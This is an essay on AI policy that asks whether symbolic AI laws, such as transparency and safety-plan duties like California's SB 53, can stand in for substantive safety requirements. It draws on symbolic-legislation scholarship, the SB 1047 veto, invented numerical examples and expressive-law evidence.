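# Can symbolic AI legislation substitute for substantive safety requirements?

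## What makes an AI law symbolic rather than substantive?

Governments have begun to pass laws on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, and these laws differ considerably in what they require of developers. One law might require a developer to write and publish a safety plan. Another might forbid the developer to release a model if the chance that it helps someone make a biological weapon exceeds a stated figure. A company can comply with the first law by posting a document, whatever its model can do. Under the second, someone has to measure the risk, and the company may then have to retrain the model, add safeguards or keep the model in-house.

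Critics often call much of what governments have passed and companies have pledged "symbolic", meaning that it gives the appearance of control without making AI safer. Defenders answer that such measures coordinate expectations, reveal information that regulators lacked and prepare for stronger rules. Symbolic legislation is law that does much for its makers' standing or for public feeling but little about the harm it names, whether by design or not. A substantive safety requirement is a legal duty to reach a stated level of safety, or to refrain from a stated act, that someone other than the regulated company can check and enforce. Political scientists and lawyers developed the idea of symbolic law long before the AI debate, in work on liquor, smog and factory chimneys.

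### Laws that reassure

Statutes that promised to rein in an industry often failed to move money or power in the promised direction, yet the public that had wanted them went quiet. The common explanation was apathy. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), the political scientist Murray Edelman objected that nobody can observe apathy, whereas anyone can see that a group has stopped pressing for something. People may stop because they never cared, because they see no hope of change, or because they have got what they wanted. Edelman asked what they had got. A group can have an interest in resources, meaning goods or freedom to act, and in symbols, meaning signs that someone has dealt with a threat to it. A statute can satisfy the interest in symbols and leave the resources where they were. The article became a chapter of Edelman's 1964 book, *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*, which looked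 more widely at how politics shapes what people want and fear.

In *Symbolic Crusade* (1963), a study of the American temperance movement, Joseph Gusfield interpreted the campaign for Prohibition as a contest over prestige between an older Protestant middle class and newer, largely Catholic, city populations. In his account, passing the law satisfied its supporters by affirming that the state honoured their way of life, whether or not anybody stopped drinking.

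Neither book gives much help in telling a symbolic law from one that simply failed. Newig (2007), in *Symbolic Environmental Legislation and Societal Self-Deception*, tries to supply a test. It rates a law on two scales, based on what lawmakers could foresee when they passed it: how well the law would address the problem that prompted it, and how well it would serve the lawmakers themselves, for instance by relieving public pressure. A law is symbolic if they could foresee that it would do little about the problem but benefit them politically. Both scales are continuous, so a law can be more or less symbolic.

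Ferraro's (2024) review of the concept, *La legislación simbólica*, explains that Newig expects symbolic legislation when public pressure is high and either no statute could solve the problem or politicians think the short-term drawbacks of the real solution outweigh its benefits. Legislators then pretend they can solve the problem, or they pass something that resembles the solution. The public usually cannot tell, because it lacks the information and time to work through the details. Ferraro also draws on legal philosopher Andrei Marmor's idea of legislative double-talk, in which a single statute sends different messages to different audiences. For example, voters learn that their representatives have tightened the rules on party donations, while donors and their lawyers read the clauses that loosen them.

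Newig's main example is a German law against summer smog. Ground-level ozone damages the lungs, and in a 1993 poll 72 percent of Germans supported a general traffic ban in big urban areas once ozone passed set limits. The car industry opposed even temporary speed limits, which it saw as a precedent for a permanent limit on the motorways. In July 1993 the state of Hesse went ahead alone and ordered lower speeds whenever ozone rose above 240 micrograms per cubic metre. It lowered the threshold to 215 a year later and called three alarms in July and August 1994. Under pressure from the Hessian rule, the federal government brought forward a national law in 1995.

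The national law provided for driving bans, which sounds tougher than a speed limit, but only under narrow conditions. At least three measuring stations, 50 to 250 kilometres apart, had to record ozone levels above 240 micrograms. Two of them normally had to be in the state concerned, and the same levels had to be forecast for the next day. Even then, cars with modern catalytic converters were exempt, and owners of older cars could get permission to drive to work or on holiday. In *Bodennahes Ozon*, Teufel, Arnold and colleagues (1999) applied these criteria to readings from about 350 stations for 1990 to 1995. Ozone had exceeded the limit 496 times, but the criteria would have triggered an alarm on only one day, 9 August 1992, in two states.

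Teufel and colleagues estimate that a ban could have cut that day's emissions of nitrogen oxides by about 6 percent and of hydrocarbons by about 9 percent. But because the ban almost never came into force, they estimate the law's effect on ozone above the European health limit at around 0.015 percent. Greenpeace commissioned the study, which is a reason for some care with the modelling. The count of alarm days doesn't depend on that modelling, only on the official readings and the text of the law.

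In 2000 and 2001 Newig interviewed politicians who had been responsible for the law. By Ferraro's account, they had known it would have no practical effect, had not wanted it to have one, and passed it to relieve public pressure. It did relieve that pressure. Press coverage of ozone dropped abruptly after the law passed, whereas interest in environmental subjects normally fades slowly, so Newig credits the law rather than boredom. This is one case, and the interviews took place five years after the law passed, but politicians rarely gain from admitting such a thing, and the alarm count supports what they said. Newig also holds citizens partly responsible. The "self-deception" of the title is their own readiness to be fooled by a law whose exemptions for commuting and holidays let them oppose smog and keep driving.

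In *Symbolische Umweltgesetzgebung* (2003), Newig hypothesizes that symbolic laws are more likely when legislators are under pressure to act on a problem but the burdens of solving it exceed the perceived benefits, when they can selectively serve conflicting interests, when the subject is too complex for voters to follow, and when the people to be regulated are many and varied. Most of these conditions fit AI, but the last doesn't fit the most capable models, because only a few companies train them. In that respect alone, AI developers should be easier to regulate substantively than German drivers were.

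### Does a symbolic law have to deceive?

The German politicians knew what they were doing, and some scholars make such awareness part of the definition of symbolic law. *Symbolic Legislation Under Judicial Control* treats deception as essential, in that the law cannot achieve its official purposes and its real ones stay hidden. Fernández Blanco (2025), in *Symbolic Legislation, Efficacy, Effectiveness and Legislative Error*, disagrees, arguing that legislators can produce a mainly symbolic law by mistake. On this account, such a law fails in practice, either because people don't follow it and courts don't apply it or because it misses its goal, and it also carries a further meaning that at least part of the community values. Lin, in *Fig Leaves, Pipe Dreams, and Myopia*, draws a similar line within environmental law. A fig leaf is a policy that appears to address a problem without necessarily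 solving it, while a pipe dream is a flawed policy that its makers adopt in good faith.

It seems better to leave motive out of the definition of a symbolic AI law. Newig had candid interviews to draw on, and hardly anyone studying a recent AI statute does. A sincere legislator can also write a useless rule, and the sincerity doesn't help the people whom the rule fails to protect. Motive does matter for getting a better law next time, because a legislator who made an error may want to correct it.

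Fernández Blanco also distinguishes a law's efficacy from its effectiveness. A law has efficacy when the people it addresses know of it and do what it prescribes, and it has effectiveness when the result its makers wanted follows. Bans on smoking in restaurants have usually had both, since people mostly comply and fewer of them fall ill. A law that tells AI developers to publish safety plans could well have efficacy without effectiveness. Every developer might comply fully by publishing on time while the models stayed as dangerous as before.

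Some Dutch legal theorists, chiefly Bart van Klink and Willem Witteveen, use "symbolic" almost as a compliment. As Schwitters (2016) explains in *How Law Matters*, by the 1990s regulating through clear commands backed by sanctions seemed to be failing in complex fields where legislators lacked expertise and citizens disagreed about values. Van Klink and Witteveen proposed that legislators write only general clauses, and that officials, experts and the people under the law work out together what the clauses mean in practice. In their view, taking part gives people a reason to comply, and the law gives them a shared vocabulary for debating its meaning. Such a law is deliberately vague, and it is symbolic because it stands for something larger, such as human dignity or equality.

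Defences of flexible AI rules use some of the same arguments, and the case is fair where knowledge changes from month to month. Schwitters is sympathetic but asks why, if law works by persuasion, a legislator's arguments should carry more weight than anyone else's. Schwitters answers that they borrow weight from the legislator's formal authority and power to enforce, which the Dutch theorists had set aside as old-fashioned. Coercion in the background can help bring about honest agreement. Van Klink later accepted that coercion cannot be ignored, and also conceded that no purely scientific test separates good symbolic law from bad. In an AI law, an open clause such as "manage serious risks appropriately" could start a real argument among developers, regulators and outside experts, but only if the regulator can ultimately impose an answer.

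### Strict on paper, idle in practice

Some symbolic laws are vague or full of exemptions, but the best-known American example, section 112 of the US Clean Air Act, was extremely strict. Congress wrote it in 1970 to control hazardous air pollutants, meaning substances that can be expected to cause deaths or serious illness. John Dwyer's article *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990) is about this section.

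Section 112 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list each pollutant it judged hazardous and, within a short deadline, issue an emission standard that protected health with a margin of safety. The agency could not consider cost or whether any technology could meet the standard. This was demanding but possible for a substance with a safe dose. Many of the substances cause cancer, however, and for a carcinogen with no known safe dose, the literal reading of the law pointed to zero emissions, which for some plants meant closing.

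The EPA avoided issuing strict rules by listing few pollutants, since listing was the only step where it had a choice. *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation* explains that a strict rule had to follow every listing, so the cautious course was to list very little. In sixteen years the agency listed a handful of pollutants, and it was slow to regulate even those. Environmental groups saw the problem and fought for a trade in which the agency would list far more substances and they would accept standards based on the best available technology. According to *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992), the old system produced standards for seven substances in two decades.

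Dwyer's explanation is political. Members of Congress took credit for voting to protect health regardless of cost, and left the agency with a command that nobody could carry out. In Ferraro's summary of the argument, the agency responded by interpreting the statute very freely and delaying long enough to postpone judicial review. The promise of risk-free air also raised expectations that no regulator could meet and polarised the debate. Graham, in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing*, puts more of the blame on drafting. Congress tried to get ambitious results by taking away the agency's discretion, but it gave no guidance on what counted as hazardous, and it imposed short deadlines and very stringent rules. The two accounts are compatible, since both describe a law that, whatever Congress intended, helped its members politically more than it improved air quality.

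In 1990 Congress replaced the scheme. It listed more than 100 pollutants in the statute itself, so the agency could no longer avoid regulating them, and it told the EPA to base its standards on what control technology can achieve. For existing plants in the larger industrial categories, the standard must be at least as strict as the average limit that the best-performing 12 percent already meet. The statute, as given in AirKnowledge's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Handout*, defines a major source as a site that can emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. The agency considers health later, when it reviews the remaining risk. The 1990 wording is weaker than that of 1970, but it gave the agency a task it could carry out.

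An AI law could repeat the mistake of the 1970 Clean Air Act. A ban on releasing any model that poses a risk of catastrophe would attract attention, but a regulator with no accepted way to measure that risk could well put off the finding that would require it to act, as the EPA did. The law's 1990 amendments may offer a fix worth copying. A legislature that cannot yet measure catastrophic risk can still require each developer to match the security and testing of the most careful companies in the field, which inspectors can observe.

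### Four questions for each duty

AI legislators mostly reach for procedural duties. A procedural duty is a duty to assess, document, publish or report, with no set limit on the risk itself. Publishing a safety plan, as California's SB 53 requires of the companies that train the most capable models, is an example. There are decent reasons for the preference, given how hard it is to measure the risks. And a procedural duty need not be symbolic: an incident report may reach an official who acts on it, whereas the strict limits of section 112 lay mostly idle for twenty years. The wording of a statute is therefore a poor guide, and four questions do better:

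1. Does the duty limit the risk, or only describe it?
2. Can an outsider check whether the company has met it?
3. Does a breach have consequences?
4. Does the regulator have the staff and the powers to act?

Newig's book assesses environmental laws on similar criteria, including whether a rule suits its goal, whether anyone can enforce it and whether people are likely to obey it.

A numerical limit does not by itself show that a law is substantive, since the German ozone law had one. Teufel and colleagues used a better test. They applied the rule to past records and counted how often it would have stopped anything. For an AI law, this means using whatever test results exist to check which of the models already released the limit would have held back. If it would have held back none, the limit may still be useful for later, more capable models, but its supporters cannot claim that it makes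 today's models any safer.

AI is harder for outsiders to check than smog was. Ozone readings came from public stations, and an inspector can put an instrument in a chimney. An AI developer usually holds the model, the tests and the results, so outsiders often see only what the company chooses to release. They can check compliance with a duty to let an independent evaluator run a named test on the model, but not with a duty to "consider" risks, because no outsider can show that the company failed to do so.

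Consequences include fines, orders to stop and lawsuits, and their effect depends on how large they are relative to the gain from breaking the rule. A company that expects to make billions from a release can treat a fine of a million as one of its costs. Section 112 shows that a regulator's legal powers are not enough when using them would require a step no official dares to take. Staff matter just as much, because an agency that receives a long technical report on a model's abilities needs people who can tell whether the tests were any good.

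The questions apply to individual duties because statutes nearly always mix symbolic and substantive provisions. Fernández Blanco observes that entirely symbolic laws are unusual and that symbolic norms more often appear in laws whose other provisions have practical effects. The EU AI Act, for example, bans a few uses of AI outright and attaches documentation duties to many others. Judging the act as a whole would group together provisions that have little in common.

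Suppose a statute requires a developer to publish a safety plan, follow that plan, report serious incidents within two weeks, and withhold any model that fails a test run by a government laboratory. Suppose also that a competent agency enforces the statute with large fines. The withholding duty passes all four questions and is substantive. The reporting duty doesn't limit what the developer may do, but it is enforceable and gives the agency facts it would not otherwise have. The publication duty, on its own, is the most likely of the four to be symbolic, particularly if the statute sets no standard for what the plan must contain. The duty to follow the plan is harder to classify, because it limits what the developer may do and outsiders can check its conduct against the plan, but the developer chose the limit. Its value depends on how strict the plan is and whether the developer may weaken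 it before a release.

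## How could a weak AI law raise or lower total risk?

Whether a weak AI law raises or lowers total risk depends on how people react to it as well as on what it requires. The German ozone law left the air roughly as it was, but it also ended newspaper coverage of the subject, and with it much of the pressure for a law that might have worked. Because an AI law exists, companies might release more models, or people might trust models with more. Legislators might consider the matter closed, or they might learn enough from the first law to write a better one.

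People were already arguing about such reactions in 2024, when California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill partly because he thought it could give the public a false sense of security.

### The veto of SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, and versions made from them through substantial further training. Before training such a model, the bill required a developer to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure doing at least $500 million of damage, and record its tests in enough detail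 for others to repeat them.

The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state attorney general. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

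The ban on release comes close to a substantive safety requirement. Its weakness is that "unreasonable" doesn't specify a level of risk. But the bill required courts to consider how a developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, which is similar to the Clean Air Act's later reliance on the best-performing plants.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it applied stringent standards to even the basic functions of large systems, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on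 evidence about what AI systems can do.

The bill did leave small models uncovered, but without it, large models faced none of these duties either. The veto could lower risk only if misplaced confidence in the bill would have done more harm through small models than the bill would have prevented through large ones, or if a better law followed. Newsom gave no evidence for the first and could only hope for the second. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a press release from the California Senate. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to regulating uses instead of models, arguing that nobody can enforce restrictions on what users do with an unsafe system once they have it.

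California did pass another law, SB 53, the following year. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, state legislators turned to transparency partly because of the fight over SB 1047, and dropped some of that bill's most controversial provisions, including liability for developers. Like SB 1047, SB 53 applies only to large developers of the most advanced models, but it requires less of them. If partial coverage creates a false sense of security, as Newsom warned when he vetoed SB 1047, the warning applies at least as well to SB 53.

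### The same warning against weaker laws

Others warn of false security to argue for stricter laws. In *Against AI Half Measures*, the legal scholars Hartzog, Richards and colleagues define a half measure as a policy "not forceful or decisive enough" for the risks of AI. They discuss transparency, technical improvements such as reducing bias, ethical principles that companies set for themselves, and tools that give individuals control over their data. They think all are worth having as parts of a larger scheme, but that alone they may fail to protect people while leaving the impression that lawmakers have done enough.

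Their evidence comes mostly from privacy law, where they say companies turned duties to assess and certify into box-checking without changing their business models. They want duties of loyalty and care, rules on how companies design AI systems, and outright bans on the most dangerous uses. In *We Need Stronger Safeguards from Artificial Intelligence*, Hartzog calls for bans on emotion recognition, biometric surveillance in public spaces, predictive policing and social scoring. A legislature can name these practices in advance, but it is harder to write a clear ban for a general model whose dangerous abilities nobody has found yet.

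Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry on technical grounds in *Beyond Benchmarks*. Regulators can rely on crash tests because physics lets them predict how a car will perform in other conditions. A car that withstands a crash at 50 kilometres an hour, for example, should also withstand one at a lower speed. Nobody has a comparable theory for deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, so good results on one set of questions do not guarantee good behaviour on another.

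Their example is a regulator who tests a talking toy on a list of safe and dangerous requests. If every dangerous request on the list contains the word "help", the toy could pass by refusing any request with that word. It might then explain bomb-making to a child who asks without saying "help". They propose requiring human approval in high-risk uses and clear warnings about possible failures in other uses.

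This argument applies to strict laws at least as much as to weak ones, since a legal limit on risk usually needs a test. Testing is still useful. If a model helps a tester break into a secure network, the regulator knows for certain that the model can do so. But if testers find nothing dangerous, that may only mean they asked the wrong questions.

A third complaint is about how long a weak law would last. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step for a state but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework, and quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". The law holds companies to their own published commitments but sets no minimum for them, and a company can drop one by publishing a new policy. It provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney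 general's suspicions. A company that found a catastrophic risk in a model already in use would have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

ARI considers these gaps tolerable for a while in a state law, because legislatures like California's pass hundreds of bills a year and can return to the subject. Congress may take years to update a law even when its members broadly agree that it needs updating. ARI therefore accepts the same text as state law but opposes it as federal law.

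### Transparency as a first step

Defenders of transparency laws mostly admit that these laws are incomplete. In *Regulating the Frontier*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point", arguing that detailed rules cannot keep up with AI. Bailey had already complained in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026) that the United States had no reliable way to measure the risk of the most advanced models and no institution built to act on it. If he is right, a legislature that set a numerical legal limit now would largely be guessing.

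Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, describe an evidence dilemma in which legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma, since companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies check the claims, and later laws can draw on what they learn. The report calls SB 53 a "critical first step" that should not be the last. California still has to strengthen the outside evaluation of models and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. *Radical Optionality* makes a more general case for building capable regulators, with flexible powers and access to information, while putting almost no burden on companies.

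ARI and the Carnegie writers disagree less than they seem to, since both want someone to verify what companies disclose. ARI says SB 53 has no mechanism for this, while Singer and colleagues treat verification as something California can build as it implements the law. If California never builds it, the case for SB 53 as a first step is much weaker, because unchecked disclosures would be poor evidence for the next legislature.

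Peter Salib (2025) defends imperfect bills in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*. Critics of SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act objected to vague terms, understaffed regulators and compliance costs, but Salib points out that these objections apply to almost any law. He argues that critics who reject a bill for these reasons should be able to describe a better one and give some reason to expect a legislature to offer it. Salib saw little sign of either, and he expected no federal AI safety law soon. If the alternative to an imperfect law is a worse law or none, waiting also carries risk.

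### Cost without safety

Salib supports only narrow bills about catastrophe and considers the average proposed AI bill "horrible", a view many opponents of AI legislation would share. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The bills dealt with subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision systems and rogue AI.

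Adam Thierer, in testimony to the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, warned that a patchwork of "confusing and costly" state rules would weaken the United States in its competition with China. R Street's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* raises the more specific worry that reports published under SB 53 could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities. On this view, a law could increase risk, because a disclosure meant to improve safety might help an attacker.

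Lee-Makiyama and Lozano argue in *Empires of Exceptionalism* that existing law already covers most harmful uses of AI. An insurer that discriminates by race breaks the law whether or not it uses AI. Instructions for a nuclear bomb are practically public, and terrorists can't build one because they lack fissile material. They repeat Newsom's warning about false security, and add that no model met SB 1047's thresholds at the time, which led some critics to say that the bill would have had no legal effect.

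The insurer example is persuasive against many bills about everyday uses of AI, but less persuasive against bills about the most capable models. Criminal law punishes someone who uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, but it does not generally require the developer to test the model first. The attacker also needs no rare material, and Singer and colleagues report that models have now found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

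### A worked example

Much of this disagreement comes from people considering different quantities. A weak law can change the average harm from each deployment of an AI system, the number of deployments, and the chance that a stronger law follows. Thierer stresses the companies' costs, which are a separate matter that a legislature has to weigh against the law's effect on harm.

The numbers in this example are invented, and serve only to show how the effects combine. Suppose that AI would do 100 units of harm over some period if there were no law. A weak law makes each deployment 5 percent less harmful, perhaps because some companies test a little more carefully. If nothing else changes, harm falls to 95. But suppose there is also a reassurance effect, meaning that people or firms become less careful because they believe the risk is under control, and that they deploy 10 percent more AI as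 a result. Harm is then

100 × 0.95 × 1.10 = 104.5,

which is worse than having no law. The break-even point is a rise in deployment of about 5.3 percent, because 1 ÷ 0.95 is about 1.053.

A law that halved the harm per deployment would leave total harm unchanged only if deployment doubled. So unless strong laws reassure people far more than weak ones do, reassurance is mainly a problem for weak laws. That counts against Newsom's use of the argument to oppose SB 1047, because if the bill had worked as written, canceling its benefits would have taken more misplaced confidence than canceling a milder law's. The argument does hold for models that a law leaves out, because the law does nothing to make them safer and any extra careless use adds to the harm.

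Now leave out reassurance. Suppose that a strong law would halve harm, to 50, and that it has a 30 percent chance of passing if the legislature does not pass the weak law first. Expected harm is

0.30 × 50 + 0.70 × 100 = 85.

With the weak law in place, harm is 95 rather than 100 if the strong law fails. But the weak law may also change the strong one's chances. If it takes the pressure off legislators and the chance falls to 20 percent, which would be a case of crowding out, expected harm is

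0.20 × 50 + 0.80 × 95 = 86,

slightly worse than without the weak law. If the weak law instead prepares the ground and the chance rises to 40 percent, expected harm is 77. The break-even chance is about 22 percent, so the weak law can cost the strong one nearly eight percentage points before it does net harm.

That margin shrinks if the strong law would have been more effective. If it would have cut harm by 90 percent, the break-even chance of passing it is about 26 percent, so the weak law is a mistake if it lowers that chance by just over four points. If the strong law never had a chance, the weak law crowds nothing out and its 5 percent cut is pure gain. Salib's advice to take the bill on offer makes most sense in that situation. ARI's objection to copying SB 53 into federal law is strongest where a strong law is possible and a weak one would be hard to replace.

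The effects also combine. If the weak law raises deployment by 10 percent until a strong law replaces it, harm is 104.5 when no strong law passes. To break even, the weak law would then have to raise the chance of a strong law from 30 percent to about 36 percent. A weak law that increases harm for a while could still be worth passing, but only if it makes a strong law noticeably more likely.

### What kind of evidence would supply the real numbers?

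Studies of what companies did after a law or pledge took effect can help check the 5 percent figure. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, warns that new committees, documents and internal reviews can satisfy regulators without affecting product decisions. In that case, the true figure would be close to zero.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a mathematical model to show that a weak law could even reduce safety. One company builds a general-purpose AI system and a second adapts it for a particular use. Each can spend money to make the product safer, at a cost that rises with the square of its effort, and they share revenue that grows with the product's safety. Without regulation, if the companies have equal costs and split the revenue evenly, each contributes 0.25 to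 the product's safety, for a total of 0.5.

Suppose a regulator requires only the second company to bring the product's safety up to at least 0.4. The first company can then stop spending on safety, because the second must reach 0.4 by itself or give up the product, and the second still makes a small profit by complying. The first company earns slightly more than before, and the product ends up at 0.4, a fifth less safe than with no rule. A floor of 0.3 would change nothing, since the first company would lose too much revenue by letting safety drop that far. If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the first company and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and both companies earn more. Both would have gained from agreeing to this themselves, but without a rule neither could trust the other to keep the agreement.

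The model treats safety as a single number and assumes strict penalties for every breach, so it can show that a weak rule might backfire but not how often one does. In the model, the weak rules that backfire are those that cover only how AI is used, which bears on Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how people used an AI model.

Experiments on how people behave when they believe AI is regulated provide more direct evidence about the 10 percent than surveys of trust do. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that AI laws typically raise public acceptance of AI, even when they have little substance. But people may accept AI more readily without using it more, and some of any extra use would have benefits that a count of harms leaves out.

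A weak law may make a stronger one more likely, and Illinois is a possible example. In July 2026 its governor signed an AI law modelled on those of California and New York (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The Illinois law requires yearly independent audits (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). California's SB 53 does not, though SB 1047 would have. But nobody knows what Illinois would have passed if California had passed nothing, or if Newsom had signed SB 1047.

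## Can a law change conduct without strong enforcement?

A weak AI law can reduce harm only if companies change what they do because of it, and they may have little reason to when fines are small and inspectors few. But people obey many rules even when nobody is enforcing them. Most drivers, for example, stop at a stop sign on an empty road. Legal scholars attribute this partly to the expressive function of law, its power to change behaviour by signalling what others expect, apart from its penalties.

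In *On the Expressive Function of Law*, Sunstein (1996) argues that legal statements make most sense as a way of changing social norms. He adds that legislators should not enact a statement that has bad consequences, however noble it seems. So anyone who defends an AI law by the message it sends also has to explain how that message would change what companies do.

### A rule as a meeting point

The law professor Richard McAdams gives the most exact explanation in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000). He starts with situations in which people want to match each other. For example, two shoppers lose each other in a department store and can't communicate. They could meet at the entrance on the first, second or third floor, and neither cares which, as long as they pick the same one. Each floor is a stable outcome, or equilibrium, because if both are heading there, neither gains by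 going elsewhere. A notice telling lost customers to meet on the first floor would solve the problem, even though nobody would punish a shopper for ignoring it.

When several outcomes are stable, a public rule can make one of them a focal point, an option that stands out so that people expect others to choose it. If a new country announced that traffic should keep to the right, each driver who expected the rest to obey would want to obey too. Private bodies can also create focal points, but McAdams thinks law has some advantages, including its publicity and the reputation of the officials who make it.

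In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2003) tested the theory with a game in which two players wanted different outcomes but both wanted to avoid a clash. A message highlighting one outcome tended to produce it, even when the players could see that a random mechanical process had chosen the message. A message from another participant worked better than a random one only if that participant had earned the role on merit. These results come from a laboratory, and in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, McAdams and Nadler concede that the theory is very hard to test in the field.

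According to University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, McAdams's later book *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015) adds a second mechanism, in which a law changes conduct by signalling new information. A smoking ban, for example, may persuade people that smoke is more dangerous than they had thought. Such a signal would probably have little effect on AI developers, who know more about their models than legislators do, but it might influence a hospital or bank deciding whether to buy an AI model.

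### Two companies and a test

AI safety testing can resemble the shoppers' problem. Suppose two companies are each about to release a model and must decide whether to test it for two months first. The table gives made-up payoffs for one company, and its rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 4 | 0 |
| Company skips testing | 3 | 2 |

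If two companies both test their products, they sell to customers who trust those products. If both skip testing, they share a market of warier customers. A company that tests alone arrives late and earns nothing. Each company does best to test if the other tests (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and to skip if the other skips (2 rather than 0). Both outcomes are stable, so the companies can get stuck not testing even though both would prefer that they both test.

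Whether a company tests depends on the probability, p, that it thinks its rival will test. On average, testing is worth 4p, and skipping is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so testing is the better choice if p is above two-thirds. Suppose that each company puts p at one half, so both skip. The legislature then passes a law requiring companies to test before release, with no penalty for skipping. If the law raises each company's estimate of p to 80 percent, testing is worth 3.2 and skipping 2.8. Both companies then test, which confirms what each expected of the other.

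The more a company loses by testing alone, the further the law has to shift its expectations. If a company that tested alone lost 4 rather than earning nothing, it would need to be about 86 percent sure that its rival would test too. McAdams makes a similar point about air traffic. Pilots have strong reasons to coordinate, but a crash is so terrible that they might not trust everyone else to do so voluntarily, even if the government announced how. Penalties may be needed to reassure people who want to comply that others will too.

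Compliance is also harder to secure when there are more competitors. Suppose a company has five rivals that decide independently, and any one of them could spoil the market by not complying. With the payoffs in the table, the company would have to be about 92 percent sure that each rival would comply before it was worth complying itself.

### Why the signal fails in a race

Now suppose a company that skips testing while its rival tests earns 5 instead of 3, because the first to release wins customers the second never gets back. A company then earns 5 by skipping and 4 by testing if its rival tests, and 2 by skipping and 0 by testing if its rival skips. Each company does better by skipping whatever the other does, so both skip and earn 2, although both would earn 4 if they tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma. An unenforced law doesn't change the outcome here, because even a company that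 is certain its rival will obey earns more by disobeying.

A penalty too small to deter companies by itself could still help. Suppose a company that skips testing expects to lose 1.5 through fines or cancelled contracts. Skipping is then worth 3.5 if the rival tests and 0.5 if it doesn't, while testing is still worth 4 and 0. Both companies testing is a stable outcome again, and a company will test if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. With a penalty below 1, skipping would still be the better choice whatever the rival did, and with a penalty above 2, testing would be. Between 1 and 2, the law needs both the penalty and a signal that leads companies to expect each other to test.

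Even companies that want to coordinate may settle on too little testing. McAdams notes that drivers who normally keep to the right will occasionally cross the road to take a parking space, because part of the risk falls on other people. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who neither built nor bought it. McAdams claims only that an unenforced law will produce some compliance, which may be much less than the public needs.

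### What happened when Swiss cantons dropped a one-franc fine

Until the 2000s, the evidence for expressive effects was mostly anecdotal. Berkeley, for example, required dog owners to clean up after their pets, and many apparently did, with hardly any enforcement. But nobody had compared Berkeley with a similar city that had no such law.

Funk (2004), in *Is there an expressive function of Law?*, studied Swiss parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999. In 1951, five cantons required citizens to vote and fined those who didn't, usually one franc (less than a dollar). Four of them later abolished the duty, at different times. Funk compared the change in their turnout with the change in other cantons, controlling for lasting differences between cantons, national swings at each election, and changes in factors such as age and unemployment. Abolition reduced turnout by 6 to 10 percentage points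 on average.

The fine for not voting was probably too small to explain the fall in turnout. Postal voting, which cantons introduced during the same period, saved voters much more trouble than a franc was worth, but it had no significant effect on turnout. Funk concluded that the duty to vote had itself brought people to the polls.

The effect varied widely by canton. Abolition reduced turnout by 16 to 18 points in Aargau and by roughly 5 to 11 in Thurgau and St Gallen, but Funk could detect no effect in Zurich. The effect was largest where people were still obeying the law. About 80 percent voted in Aargau when the duty ended, against 40 to 50 percent in the other three cantons. Zurich had also raised its fine from 1 franc to 10, and Funk suspects that the higher fine led people to see not voting as something they could pay for without guilt.

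Funk's evidence comes from only four changes in the law. Turnout in St Gallen had already dropped sharply before the canton abolished the duty to vote, and when Funk allowed each canton its own trend, only Aargau still showed a clear fall. The fines were also more than a signal, because they reminded people of the duty every year and the officials who collected them knew who hadn't voted.

In 2015, the Indian state of Karnataka made voting in local elections compulsory with no penalty for not voting, and turnout in village elections rose by 6.5 to 14 percentage points, according to the University of Georgia's *‘Toothless’ compulsory voting can increase voter turnout*. But data from 116 countries, described in the University of Georgia's *Enforcement key to mandatory voting*, suggest that compulsory voting has about twice the effect when there are sanctions.

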